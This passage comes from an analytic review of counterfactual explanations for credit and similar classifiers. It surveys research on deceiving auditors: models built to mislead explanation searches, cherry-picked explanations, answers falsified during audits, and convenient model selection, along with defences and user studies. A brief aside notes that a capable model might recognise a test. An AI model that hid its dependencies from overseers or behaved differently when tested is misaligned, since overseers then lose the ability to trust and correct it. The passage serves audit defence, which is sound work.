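Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of features that the two explanations change. The measure depends on the order of the two, since a long explanation may change every feature that a short one does, and others as well. For the random forests, 52.0% of the features changed by the whole-case version of NICE were missing from the sparsest version's edits, but none of the features changed by the sparsest version were missing from the whole-case version's edits. Both versions take their values from the same real case, so the 52.0% means only that one edit contains the other, and the two hardly conflict.

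### One refused credit application

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) used what they describe as ten algorithms to look for counterfactuals for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset whom the model had refused. Their table lists nine algorithms, one of which found no counterfactual.

| Method | Features changed |
|---|---|
| SEDC | bank account |
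| DiCE | other investments |
| CBR | bank account, residence time |
| NICE (sparsity) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (proximity) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings, age |
| NICE (realism) | residence time, employment time, savings, age, home status, occupation, housing expense |
| NICE (whole real case) | residence time, employment time, savings, age, home status, occupation, housing expense, job status |
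| WIT | all 14 features, including sex |
| GeCo | no counterfactual found |

Goethals and colleagues point out that choosing a suitable algorithm can bring any feature into the explanation. This depends entirely on WIT, which returned a real case that differs from the applicant in every feature. The other seven explanations change ten features between them, and none changes sex. Leaving a feature out is easier. SEDC and DiCE each change one feature, and not the same one, so any feature can be avoided by choosing one of these two methods.

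By comparing the explanations, an overseer can also identify unnecessary changes without querying the model again. SEDC's result shows that changing the bank account entry alone is enough, so CBR's change to residence time was unnecessary. The NICE edit that favours proximity is the same as the one that favours sparsity, except that it also changes age, so that change was unnecessary too.

### Where the disagreement comes from

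Two people with the same list of valid counterfactuals may still disagree about which is closest. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any one of five edits would get her the loan.

| Edit | Income | Other changes | Features changed | Scaled distance |
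|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +€3,000 | gender | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | +€5,000 | permanent job, 5 years older | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | +€1,000 | permanent job, 1 year older | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | +€10,000 | gender, 2 years older | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | +€5,000 | gender, permanent job, 5 years older | 4 | 1.803 |

Edit A ranks first by fewest features changed. Edit C, which does not involve gender, ranks first by straight-line distance after scaling. The scaling divides each numerical change by the range of that feature among the applicant and the candidates, so a candidate that ranks lower can still affect which one ranks first. If edit D raised income by €20,000 instead of €10,000, the income range would double, A's distance would fall to 1.011 and C's to 1.021, and A would rank first by both measures.

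Most methods pursue several aims at once, and how they combine those aims also affects which counterfactual they return. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) compared ways of handling two aims, closeness to the original and location in a dense region of the data, while keeping the measure of each fixed. They minimised a weighted sum of the two, optimised each subject to a limit on the other, and optimised each alone. On both datasets they tried, the resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data, near different parts of the decision boundary. They plotted only one case from each dataset, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

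Most methods do not search every possible edit, so the search procedure affects which counterfactual they find. The proximity and sparsity versions of NICE use the same procedure with different aims, and they change mostly the same features. For the random forests, 17.2% of the features that the proximity version changed were missing from the sparsity version's edits, and 7.7% of the features that the sparsity version changed were missing from the proximity version's. SEDC also looks for small edits but searches differently, and 63.0% of the features that the sparsity version of NICE changed were missing from SEDC's edits. This suggests that the procedure can matter more than the stated aim, although NICE and SEDC may also try different replacement values.

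Some procedures involve chance. One version of DiCE replaces a randomly chosen feature with a value from another case in the training data, then replaces more features at a time until the output changes, and returns that input. Hinns and colleagues ran it on census data with 50 random seeds for training the random forest and 50 for the search. They did this once with every feature free to change and once with sensitive features such as sex and marital status held fixed, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. The search seed caused more variation than the training seed, and switching to another version of DiCE caused more still.

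The experiment also compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the sensitive features could change. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search, which could not change those features, changed fewer features on average. The unrestricted search had therefore missed shorter explanations in those pairs, because it could make any edit that the restricted search could. The experiment compares averages of sparsity, closeness and realism, so it does not show how often a new seed changes which features an explanation names.

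The choice of which features may change still affects the result, however good the search is. In the invented example, holding gender fixed rules out edits A, D and E, whatever the distance. In the Australian case, an explainer who allowed only changes to savings and employment might find no counterfactual. All these comparisons also hold the model fixed. Equally accurate models can disagree too, and according to *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025), it is then not obvious how to determine counterfactuals.

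### Choices that belong to the explainer

Barocas and colleagues argue that these settings are substantive choices made by whoever explains the decision, not technical details that software can fill in. Their example of two lenders showed that the data cannot determine how to measure distance. Choosing which features may change requires a view of what people can do, including whether one feature can change while another stays the same. Neither the law nor the technical proposals specifies these settings, so the decision maker chooses them as it sees fit.

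Whoever generates a counterfactual must also choose which outcome it aims for. A lender sets an interest rate as well as approving or refusing a loan, so the counterfactual has to aim for a loan on particular terms. Barocas and colleagues imagine a careful borrower who would accept only a low rate. If the lender tells her how to qualify for a high-interest loan, she doesn't learn how to get the loan she wants, and may not realise that it was possible. The lender could aim for the rate it thinks is right for her, or the rate that earns it the most.

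Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the principal reasons that US credit law requires lenders to give for a refusal. Official guidance suggests that lenders can find these reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers, and neither is meant to find what would have changed the decision. Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between principal reasons and counterfactuals, because principal reasons justify the refusal, while counterfactuals help the applicant do better next time.

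Barocas and colleagues' argument is strongest where the explainer and the recipient want different things, and they ask that decision makers at least disclose the method they used. It applies less to auditors who can query the model themselves, because these auditors choose the distance, the permitted features and the target, and have no reason to favour the lender. Even so, two honest auditors could make different choices and publish different explanations of the same refusal. The argument does not cover random seeds, but somebody who reruns a search with different seeds and decides when to stop is also choosing an explanation, even without intending to mislead.

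### From one counterfactual to "the reason"

Brughmans and colleagues stress that counterfactuals can differ without any of them being wrong. "With a bank account, the model would have approved" and "with other investments, the model would have approved" can both be true, because each describes the model's output for a different edited application. Anyone can check each claim by running the edited application through the model. Two valid counterfactuals would contradict each other only if they gave different outputs for the same edited input.

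Neither statement shows that the model refused the applicant only because they had no bank account. Somebody who saw only SEDC's explanation might conclude that investments were irrelevant, but DiCE's explanation shows that they mattered. Goethals and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the fact that a model's decision generally has no single true internal reason.

Amgoud and Cooper make this precise with the classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. Suppose "the reason" must be a necessary reason in their sense, meaning that every replacement of it changes the output. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier picks the mountain. Any change to the temperature or the activity alone changes that choice, so there are two reasons. Changing both may not change it, since the classifier also picks the mountain on a freezing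 day with a friend who likes skiing.

On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema, and there is no such reason, because changing either feature or both does not guarantee a different choice. The classifier would still pick the cinema if the day were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing.

They prove that the gap is general. No method can always return an explanation, build it only from parts of the actual input, and guarantee that every replacement of those parts changes the output. The familiar distance-based methods lack the last two properties whatever distance they use, so a better distance could make them agree more often but would not close the gap.

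### Reporting several counterfactuals

If one counterfactual is too few, an obvious remedy is to report several. Wachter and colleagues already suggested in 2017 that a diverse set might often help more than the closest counterfactual alone. Laugel and colleagues reviewed 33 methods for producing such sets. Many of them fit a formula like this one:

$$\{e_1^*,\dots,e_k^*\}=\arg\min_{e_1,\dots,e_k}\ \mathrm{agg}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{pen}_x(e_i),\ \varphi\bigl(\mathrm{div}(e_1,\dots,e_k)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

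The penalty $\mathrm{pen}_x$ is usually distance from the original input $x$, $\mathrm{div}$ measures how much the $k$ counterfactuals differ from one another, $\varphi$ converts diversity into a penalty that shrinks as diversity grows, and $\mathrm{agg}$ combines the two parts. The formula involves all the choices of the single search and several more. Diversity may mean different positions in the data, different actions for the person, or different compromises between aims. In 26 of the 33 methods, the user sets the number of counterfactuals, and many of these methods eventually produce near-duplicates as that number increases. Ten of the methods do not explicitly build diversity into the search. Such methods typically rely on chance to produce different results.

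A long list of counterfactuals may be harder for applicants to use than a short one, and it reveals more of a company's model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that even one counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of them would let outsiders reconstruct the model. Overseers have less reason to object to a long list, because they want to learn about the model. A diverse set helps correct the belief that only one feature matters, but it cannot show that the features missing from it are irrelevant.

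An ensemble collects counterfactuals from several methods and then filters them. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a version that first removes every candidate that another beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on the rest. If too many remain, it picks the one nearest to a hypothetical counterfactual with the best value on every criterion. He reports that the chosen counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods. This comparison used the usual criteria, so it does not show that the chosen counterfactuals reveal more about the model.

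In the invented loan example, filtering the five edits by number of features changed and scaled distance leaves only A and C, because A beats B, D and E on both criteria. The ideal edit would change two features at a distance of 1.025. A exceeds that distance by 0.019, and C changes one feature too many. A is much closer to the ideal if each criterion is scaled by its range among all five edits, but A and C tie if the range is taken from those two alone. So whether the final explanation mentions gender may depend on a scaling rule that few readers would think to ask about. An overseer would do better to stop after the filtering step and report both A and C, or to keep all five edits, since D and E are also evidence about the model.

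Counting how often each feature appears across counterfactuals avoids having to choose one of them. But the count includes unnecessary changes, as the toy rule of Albini and colleagues showed, and it depends on which methods are in the collection. In the Australian case, residence time appears in six of the eight explanations, more than any other feature. The bank account appears in three and other investments in two, although changing either one alone can change the decision. Residence time leads because four of the eight explanations come from versions of NICE that copied values from the same real case. If NICE were counted only once, using its sparsest version, residence time and the bank account would each appear in three of five explanations.

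The explanations do not even establish that the model uses residence time, because every edit that changes it also changes something else. An overseer would learn more from restoring the original residence time in the sparsest NICE edit and rerunning the model than from applying another counterfactual method.

### Listing every counterfactual

If a model has few possible inputs, an overseer can try them all. The outing classifier has nine. For the freezing day and the friend who likes reading, five of the other eight inputs change the choice from the cinema. Two of those five make the day hot and also change the activity, which is unnecessary because making the day hot is enough. The other three make the day hot, change the activity to skiing, or make the day mild and the activity climbing. The last needs both of its changes. These three edits are a complete account of what would have altered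 this decision, and they don't depend on a distance measure, a search procedure or a random seed.

Another small problem in the study by Brughmans and colleagues shows some of what ordinary searches miss. The dataset parity5+5 is a standard artificial test with ten two-valued features. The correct answer depends only on whether the number of ones among five of them is odd or even. Changing any one of these five always reverses the correct answer, so a model that has learned the rule has five one-feature counterfactuals for every input. The neural network separated the two classes perfectly on the test data. Yet the ten methods together changed an average of only 4.2 features per case, so they typically missed at least one of the five. Checking all ten single changes would have taken ten queries, and checking every possible input would have taken 1,024.

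Checking every possible input soon becomes impractical. A chess dataset in the same study has 36 features, which allow about 69 billion inputs even with only two values each. A partial search can still expose a bad explanation. Hinns and colleagues point out that an overseer needs only one better counterfactual to refute the claim that an explanation is the best available, but may have to examine every candidate to confirm it.

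Exhaustive search also requires someone to choose which features may change and, for quantities such as income, which values to try. Steps of €5,000 could miss a narrow range in which the model behaves differently. A complete list may also contain thousands of edits, and shortening it for a reader means ranking them, which requires choosing a distance measure again. An overseer can at least fix the ranking method before seeing the results and keep the full list, so that others can re-rank it using a different distance measure.

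## Demonstrations that counterfactual evidence can be manipulated

One decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, which gives a company room to mislead. It can build a model that looks fair under a test it expects, or it can leave the model unchanged and choose which counterfactuals to report. A measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. Researchers have demonstrated both, nearly always with small classifiers of tabular data. Their results don't show how often companies do either, or how hard it would be with a large language model.

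### A model built to pass a known test

One way to check a lender for discrimination is to compare recourse for men and women, measured as the average distance from a refused application to the counterfactual that a search finds. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that mostly pass this check, but for which the search finds much closer counterfactuals for one group after a small, fixed shift in that group's inputs. In one example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year. A dishonest lender could apply the shift to men's applications before generating advice on how to get approved, while an auditor running the same search on the real applications would find similar distances for both sexes.

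Slack and colleagues used two datasets. German Credit describes loan applicants, and the protected group was women. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and the model predicts whether each has violent crime. The protected group was communities with a black majority, and the favourable prediction was low risk. They built a separate network to manipulate the results of each of four search methods: the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, a sparser variant of it, a method that steers towards real cases with the favourable outcome ("prototypes"), and DiCE.

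| Data | Search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, other group | Cost, other group after the shift | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2017 method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Communities and Crime | Sparser variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Communities and Crime | Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| Communities and Crime | DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |
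| German Credit | 2017 method | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8 times |
| German Credit | Sparser variant | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0 times |
| German Credit | Prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2 times |
| German Credit | DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |

In five of the eight rows, the two groups' costs differ by less than 10%, so an auditor would probably see no discrimination. The other three gaps are larger, and the prototype search on German Credit makes the model look unfair to men. The shift lowers the cost in every row. Two of the reductions reported for German Credit do not match the averages beside them, which imply 1.6 times for the 2017 method and 3.0 times for prototypes, but this does not affect the conclusion.

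The shifts, summed over all features, ranged from 0.09 to 2.5 standard deviations, and 2.5 is large for the German Credit searches, which could change only seven numerical features. The published tables also do not show how much the protected group's inputs would have to change to get a favorable outcome after the same shift. The demonstration therefore depends on a lender who applies the shift to one group only, so the discrimination comes partly from how the lender uses the model.

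Checking accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation. An ordinary network was right about 81.2% of communities and 71.1% of credit applicants, while the manipulated networks were right about 77.9% to 81.1% of communities and 69.0% to 72.0% of applicants. Checking whether the counterfactuals were realistic would not have helped much either, because those found after the shift were less often outliers than those from an ordinary network.

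### Why the search misses the closer edit

All four methods improve a candidate counterfactual in small steps and stop when no small step makes it better. They normally start from the original input, so they tend to find the nearest local minimum, which is better than all nearby points but may be far worse than a point elsewhere.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30 thousand and savings of 5 thousand, but would approve the same person with savings of 25 thousand or an income of 32 thousand. The model's score does not change with income up to 31 thousand, then rises steeply. A counterfactual search that starts at the real application and follows small improvements in the score will therefore raise savings until it reaches 25 thousand. If the search started at an income of 31.2 thousand instead, it would raise income to 32 thousand. Because of its starting point, the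 first search reports that the applicant needs a change of 20 thousand, ten times the 2 thousand that would be enough.

The traps in this experiment were mostly deliberate, though complex models can also have them by accident. On the crime data, the shift lowered the average cost under the 2017 method from 35.3 to 1.8 in the manipulated network, but raised it slightly in an ordinary network, from 19.1 to 21.4.

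Every counterfactual that the auditor finds in such a network is still valid. The applicant above would get the loan with 25 thousand in savings. The auditor's mistake is to believe that no much smaller edit would work. The auditor can therefore still infer from a changed output that the output depends on what was edited. But this kind of manipulation makes comparisons of distance unreliable, including any finding that two groups need equally large changes to get a different outcome.

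### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to change where the search starts. With the 2017 method on the crime data, starting from the average of the favourably rated communities hardly helped, leaving a reduction of 16.9 times. A random starting point lowered the reduction to 4.3 times. Starting from the original input plus random noise lowered it to 1.2 times, but the network's accuracy fell to 75.3%.

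The starting point of a search cannot change the accuracy of a finished model. Slack and colleagues report a different accuracy for each starting point, so they evidently trained a new manipulated network against each one. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the manipulator's attempt to beat a noisy search, and an honest lender would lose no accuracy if its auditor added noise.

The defence did not always lower the manipulated model's accuracy, either. For the sparser variant on the crime data, noise cut the reduction to 1.04 times at an accuracy of 79.9%. On German Credit, noise left reductions of 1.26 to 1.38 times, and another starting point did better for each of the three methods Slack and colleagues tried noise with. These results do not support their claim that noise is consistently the most effective of the three starting points.

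Limiting the search to fewer features also helped defend against the manipulation. The experiment began with all 99 features of the crime data and removed ten at a time, at random, until 59 were left. The manipulation gradually stopped producing recourse that required only small changes, and accuracy was little affected. This defence has a different drawback for an overseer, because a search that cannot change a feature cannot reveal that the model depends on it.

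A smaller model gives a manipulator less freedom to shape the score. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter made the reduction substantially smaller, but it also lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. An honest lender who used the smaller model would lose accuracy too. Slack and colleagues sensibly recommend the smallest model that is accurate enough for its purpose.

A search that provably finds the closest counterfactual would remove the problem, since it cannot stop at a local minimum. Ustun and colleagues' integer-programming solver does this for linear classifiers, but such guarantees are much harder to get for large networks. Slack and colleagues did not try to manipulate decision trees or rule lists, and they left open whether a network manipulated to work against one search method would also work against another.

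### An honest model with selected explanations

None of these defences helps if the model itself has not been manipulated but the company withholds inconvenient counterfactuals. Adding noise may even make this problem worse, because the company can then choose among random seeds.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a specification, which consists of the models considered, the search methods, and a rule for ranking the explanations they produce. Each random seed counts as a separate method, and the ranking rule must settle ties. A provider cherry-picks if it reports anything other than the top-ranked explanation. In their illustration, a lender says it prefers explanations that change few features. It tells a woman whose application it refused that she needed €10,000 more in income and two more years of work, although changing her gender alone would also have got her the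 loan. She follows the advice and gets the loan two years later. The explanation was true and useful, but it concealed that the decision depended on gender.

The definition depends on the rule the provider actually used, which an auditor cannot observe. A provider can pick a candidate after seeing them all, then announce a rule that ranks it first. In the earlier example of five edits for one refused loan, a lender that wanted to keep gender out of the explanation could report edit C and say that it ranks edits by scaled distance. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". A provider can go further and declare a single method with a single seed. The only candidate then ranks first automatically, however many other seeds the provider tried and discarded.

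How much an auditor can check depends on access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | The stated models, code, seeds and ranking rule | Whether the reported explanations follow the stated procedure |
| Part of the procedure | For example, the code without the seeds, or queries to a private model | Whether the explanations are consistent with some version of the procedure |
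| Explanations only | The reported counterfactuals | Very little, unless the provider has made a claim that they contradict |

Even an auditor with full access may not be able to detect manipulation. Hinns and colleagues ran one version of DiCE with ten seeds on a random forest trained on census data. An imaginary provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the procedure for ten people could see that some of the reported counterfactuals were not the closest. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changed features, the auditor could detect nothing from the same ten people, because different explanations often change the same number of features. The selection was detectable for eight of the first 100 people.

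If eight in a hundred is typical, a random sample of ten people would miss the selection about 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 people for a 95% chance of catching it. An auditor with full access can easily take this precaution, since running ten seeds for each of 100 people requires only 1,000 searches. It does not help against a provider that chose its stated rule to fit every reported case.

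Auditors may not be able to detect selection from the quality of the explanations, because a provider who avoids certain features does not necessarily have to accept longer or less realistic edits. In the experiment that varied the random seeds of DiCE and the forest, the search barred from changing sensitive features sometimes needed fewer changes than the unrestricted search. A new seed also often shifted the average sparsity, closeness and realism by more than the restriction did.

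Those three averages leave out a more obvious clue, which is that none of the explanations from the restricted search could change sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who counted how often each feature appeared would immediately notice that these were missing. But a provider might have an innocent reason for leaving them out, because advice on recourse ought to omit features that people cannot change. The count shows that the features were excluded, but not why, or whether the model uses them.

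Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only explanations cannot detect cherry-picking unless something limits the possible models and methods. A claim about the model can set such a limit. Suppose a lender says that its model is linear in income and gender, but applicants pool their explanations and find that it approves one sex only above €50,000 and the other only below. No linear model of those two inputs can do this, so the lender's claim must be false.

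### Explanations from an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the interests of the people involved. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the customer cannot use against it. The law mostly requires explanations in situations like the bank's, whereas much of the technical literature is written for situations like the developers'.

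Ordinary choices give the bank enough freedom to manipulate counterfactual evidence without attacking any explanation method. Using a common type of model on the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals exist. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and a random forest had none, although both made few errors. A bank that preferred not to give short, quotable reasons could choose the random forest and defend the choice on other grounds.

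Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who cannot query the model cannot tell whether the explanation fits it. They conclude that explanations are useless once an examiner has query access, because the examiner would do better to test the decisions directly for discrimination. They leave open how much an examiner can establish by querying.

The dilemma is a good reason not to rest an audit on explanations from the company under audit, but those explanations can still be useful. An explanation can point an examiner to an edit that they would not have thought of, and checking it takes one query. Explanations are also more credible when they go against the company's interest. If a lender reports that a different sex would have changed the decision, it is admitting something it had good reason to hide. Explanations that never mention sex are very weak evidence that sex had no effect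 on the lender's decisions.

Refused applicants seldom have query access, so they depend on what the law obliges the company to tell them, and that information can be misleading. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerned the customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit assessor gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had relied on an assessment that found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the assessor to disclose the formula, the customer's values in it, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check what she had been told.

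The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that neither merely handing over a complex formula nor describing every step in detail is a sufficient explanation. It said only that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result "could" be enough. It did not specify which variations a company must report, how many, or who chooses them, so that remark alone would leave room for cherry-picking.

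Other parts of the judgment are stricter. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. A single counterfactual that mentions only income would not meet the second requirement if the lender also uses sex or birthplace. The court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. That authority or court has more power than the customer to check the details, although the judgment does not require the company to let anyone query the model.

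### When overseers run their own tests

An overseer with query access has strong defenses against this kind of manipulation. They can make their own edits, keep their method private so that nobody can build a model to beat it, and set the procedure in advance so that nobody can accuse them of selecting results.

| Measure | Model built to pass a known test | Selective reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
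| The overseer makes their own edits | Reduces the risk if the edits go beyond the expected search | Removes the provider's choice of explanation | The provider may answer an audit differently from a customer |
| The overseer keeps the method private | Reduces the risk | No effect on what the provider reports | Queries may reveal the method |
| The overseer fixes the procedure beforehand | No effect | Removes the overseer's own freedom to select | A poor procedure stays poor |
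| The provider fixes its procedure and seeds beforehand | No effect | Removes selection after seeing the results | Someone has to check compliance |
| The provider keeps dated copies of its models | No effect | Prevents a switch of models after a complaint | The original model may itself be a convenient choice |

Edits that overseers make themselves are most useful when they are simple. In the example with income and savings, raising income alone by 2 thousand reveals the easier route that the search missed. Overseers can also swap the sex on many applications without running a search. But in Slack and colleagues' scheme, the lender shifts one group's applications before generating advice. An overseer who tests only the model would miss this shift, so they should also compare the advice that men and women received.

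Counterfactual tests assume that the model answers a tester as it would answer a customer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company interfered with the evidence, citing a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements on its platforms. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found in Japan. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

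Falsifying a few answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and allows only a limited gap between their approval rates. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider whose gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point needs to change only two answers. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers to 50 of the 400, their formula gives about a 22% chance of catching at least one of the changes. Paired tests are vulnerable in an even simpler way. A provider that recognises two copies of one application can give both the same answer, and the dependence disappears from the results. (A capable model might recognise a test without its provider's help, a problem for investigations of AI agents.)

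As a defence, Godinot and colleagues have the provider answer a much larger set of cases and commit to the answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, and in calculations for three datasets this often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching it. The calculations may be optimistic because they use a theorem about how many changed answers are enough to pass with high probability, and fewer might also be enough. For a dataset where one group made up only 8% of cases, detection stayed very unlikely even with 50 known answers.

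Even if the provider does not know which cases are in the sample, it still sees the whole set and could find the pairs by looking for near-identical cases. A more promising safeguard for counterfactual inputs is to submit some of the edited applications as an ordinary customer would, some time apart, and compare the answers with those from the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) also suggests comparing the answers with what the auditor would expect from a plausible model. The same paper notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives every query before answering any. Sending queries in stages makes manipulation harder and lets the overseer follow up on surprising results.

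Keeping the method private prevents a manipulator from knowing exactly what to target, but it is not a complete safeguard. Slack and colleagues note that regulators often publish their tests for accountability, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They also raise, but do not test, the possibility that a network built to deceive one search might deceive a similar one. An overseer can keep the method private and still commit to a fixed procedure by depositing the full plan with a court or another independent body before the first query and publishing it afterwards.

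Fixing the procedure in advance matters more for a flip rate, the share of inputs for which an edit changes the answer, than for a single counterfactual. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, one valid counterfactual proves a dependence even if the overseer tried a thousand edits to find it. But an overseer who tries many edits and many groups of applicants and publishes only the highest flip rate is cherry-picking.

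A provider's commitment has to cover its choice of model as well as its choice of explanation. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used ordinary methods and settings to train thousands of models on each of four small datasets, then looked for those whose error score was at most 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. At least one of these models reversed the decision for 12.8% of applicants for home equity credit, 38.4% of criminal defendants, 4.6% of people in census data and 48.5% of German Credit applicants. Requiring the models to do well on several other measures lowered the figures to 9.3%, 22.9%, 3.4% and 35.0%.

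A lender facing a complaint could therefore search for a respectable model that supports its side. An overseer who edited the inputs would get correct results for that model, and could reproduce it by retraining from the disclosed code and data. Chou and colleagues argue that only a plan registered before the search for a model, together with the code and data, would expose the choice. Their conclusion comes from reasoning about audits rather than running them.

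They also altered finished models so that one person's decision reversed while the other predictions they scored stayed the same. They say that querying the model would not reveal such a change, but inspecting the training code and data would. However, their mathematical guarantee covers only the cases they scored, not edited copies of that person's application. Making small edits to the application might therefore reveal that the reversed decision applies only to a small group of similar applications. They did not test this use of counterfactual inputs.

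Current rules do little to stop providers from choosing a convenient model. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting in which a provider must register its plan in advance. They consider registration practical for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial, but not for products that companies update constantly. For those products, they recommend keeping dated copies of each model, so that an overseer examining a disputed decision can run the edited inputs through the model that made it.

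## Experiments with people who read counterfactuals

An overseer may learn little even from honest counterfactuals. To test whether counterfactuals help people understand a model, researchers can show them some of its decisions with counterfactuals and then ask them to predict its output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used edited inputs for this, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the same examples without explanations. Asking people how well they understand the model is easier, but it measures only how well they think they understand it.

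For years researchers seldom ran either kind of test. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 counterfactual methods. Only 36 of the 117 papers they covered reported a study with users, and only seven of the methods had been compared with another method in such a study. Designers still claimed that their counterfactuals were plausible or helpful to people, mostly on the basis of computed measures such as distance. Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which distance measure matches people's sense of closeness. The first direct tests of sparsity found that people preferred edits to two or three features over edits to one.

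### Predicting the model's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, recruited 127 people online to try a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and stomach fullness. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases and saw it after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group also read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A third group saw only the answer. All three groups then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without help.

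| Group | Correct predictions over all 80 cases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got nearly four more cases right out of 80 than the answer-only group. This gain is statistically reliable but small, given that guessing would get about half the cases right. The counterfactual group did not predict reliably better than the causal group, but it was much more satisfied and trusting. The wording of the explanations therefore affected how people felt about the app more than how well they could predict it.

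Because the app was right about alcohol, people who knew the subject could predict its decisions without learning anything about the app. To separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the app, Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, gave 177 people 16 explained cases and then 16 new ones to predict. Some saw the alcohol app, while others saw the same cases relabelled as a chemical safety app, about which they had no prior knowledge. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. Across both types of explanation, they were right 66% of the time about the alcohol app and 56% about the chemical app. There was no group without explanations.

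Another 184 people each saw one of the two apps with every decision reversed and the explanations changed to match, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. Participants' accuracy on the alcohol app fell to 42%, worse than guessing. It was 52% on the chemical app, yet people were more confident about the alcohol app. Celar and Byrne conclude that participants relied on what they knew about drinking rather than on what they had seen the app do.

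A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that prior knowledge raises accuracy on the correct app by as much as it lowers accuracy on the reversed one, and that learning from the examples adds the same amount to both. The results of 66% and 42% then imply that prior knowledge shifted accuracy by 12 percentage points and learning raised it by only 4. For the chemical app, the same calculation gives 2 points for prior knowledge and again 4 for learning.

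These readers kept predicting the sensible answer after seeing 16 explanations that contradicted it. This is worrying for oversight, because overseers particularly need to notice when a model departs from common sense. But no real product would reverse every decision, and more examples might have changed the readers' minds.

Celar and Byrne did find an advantage for counterfactuals when they asked 173 other people whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. These people's choices matched the correct app's decisions more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations. But counterfactuals did better in only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better in six. The task measured whether people made the same decision as the app, not whether they could predict the app's decision.

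In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated model, a random forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. They divided 236 people into four groups. One group saw no explanations, and another saw a score for each feature's importance. A third saw a single counterfactual, a changed house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The last saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single one.

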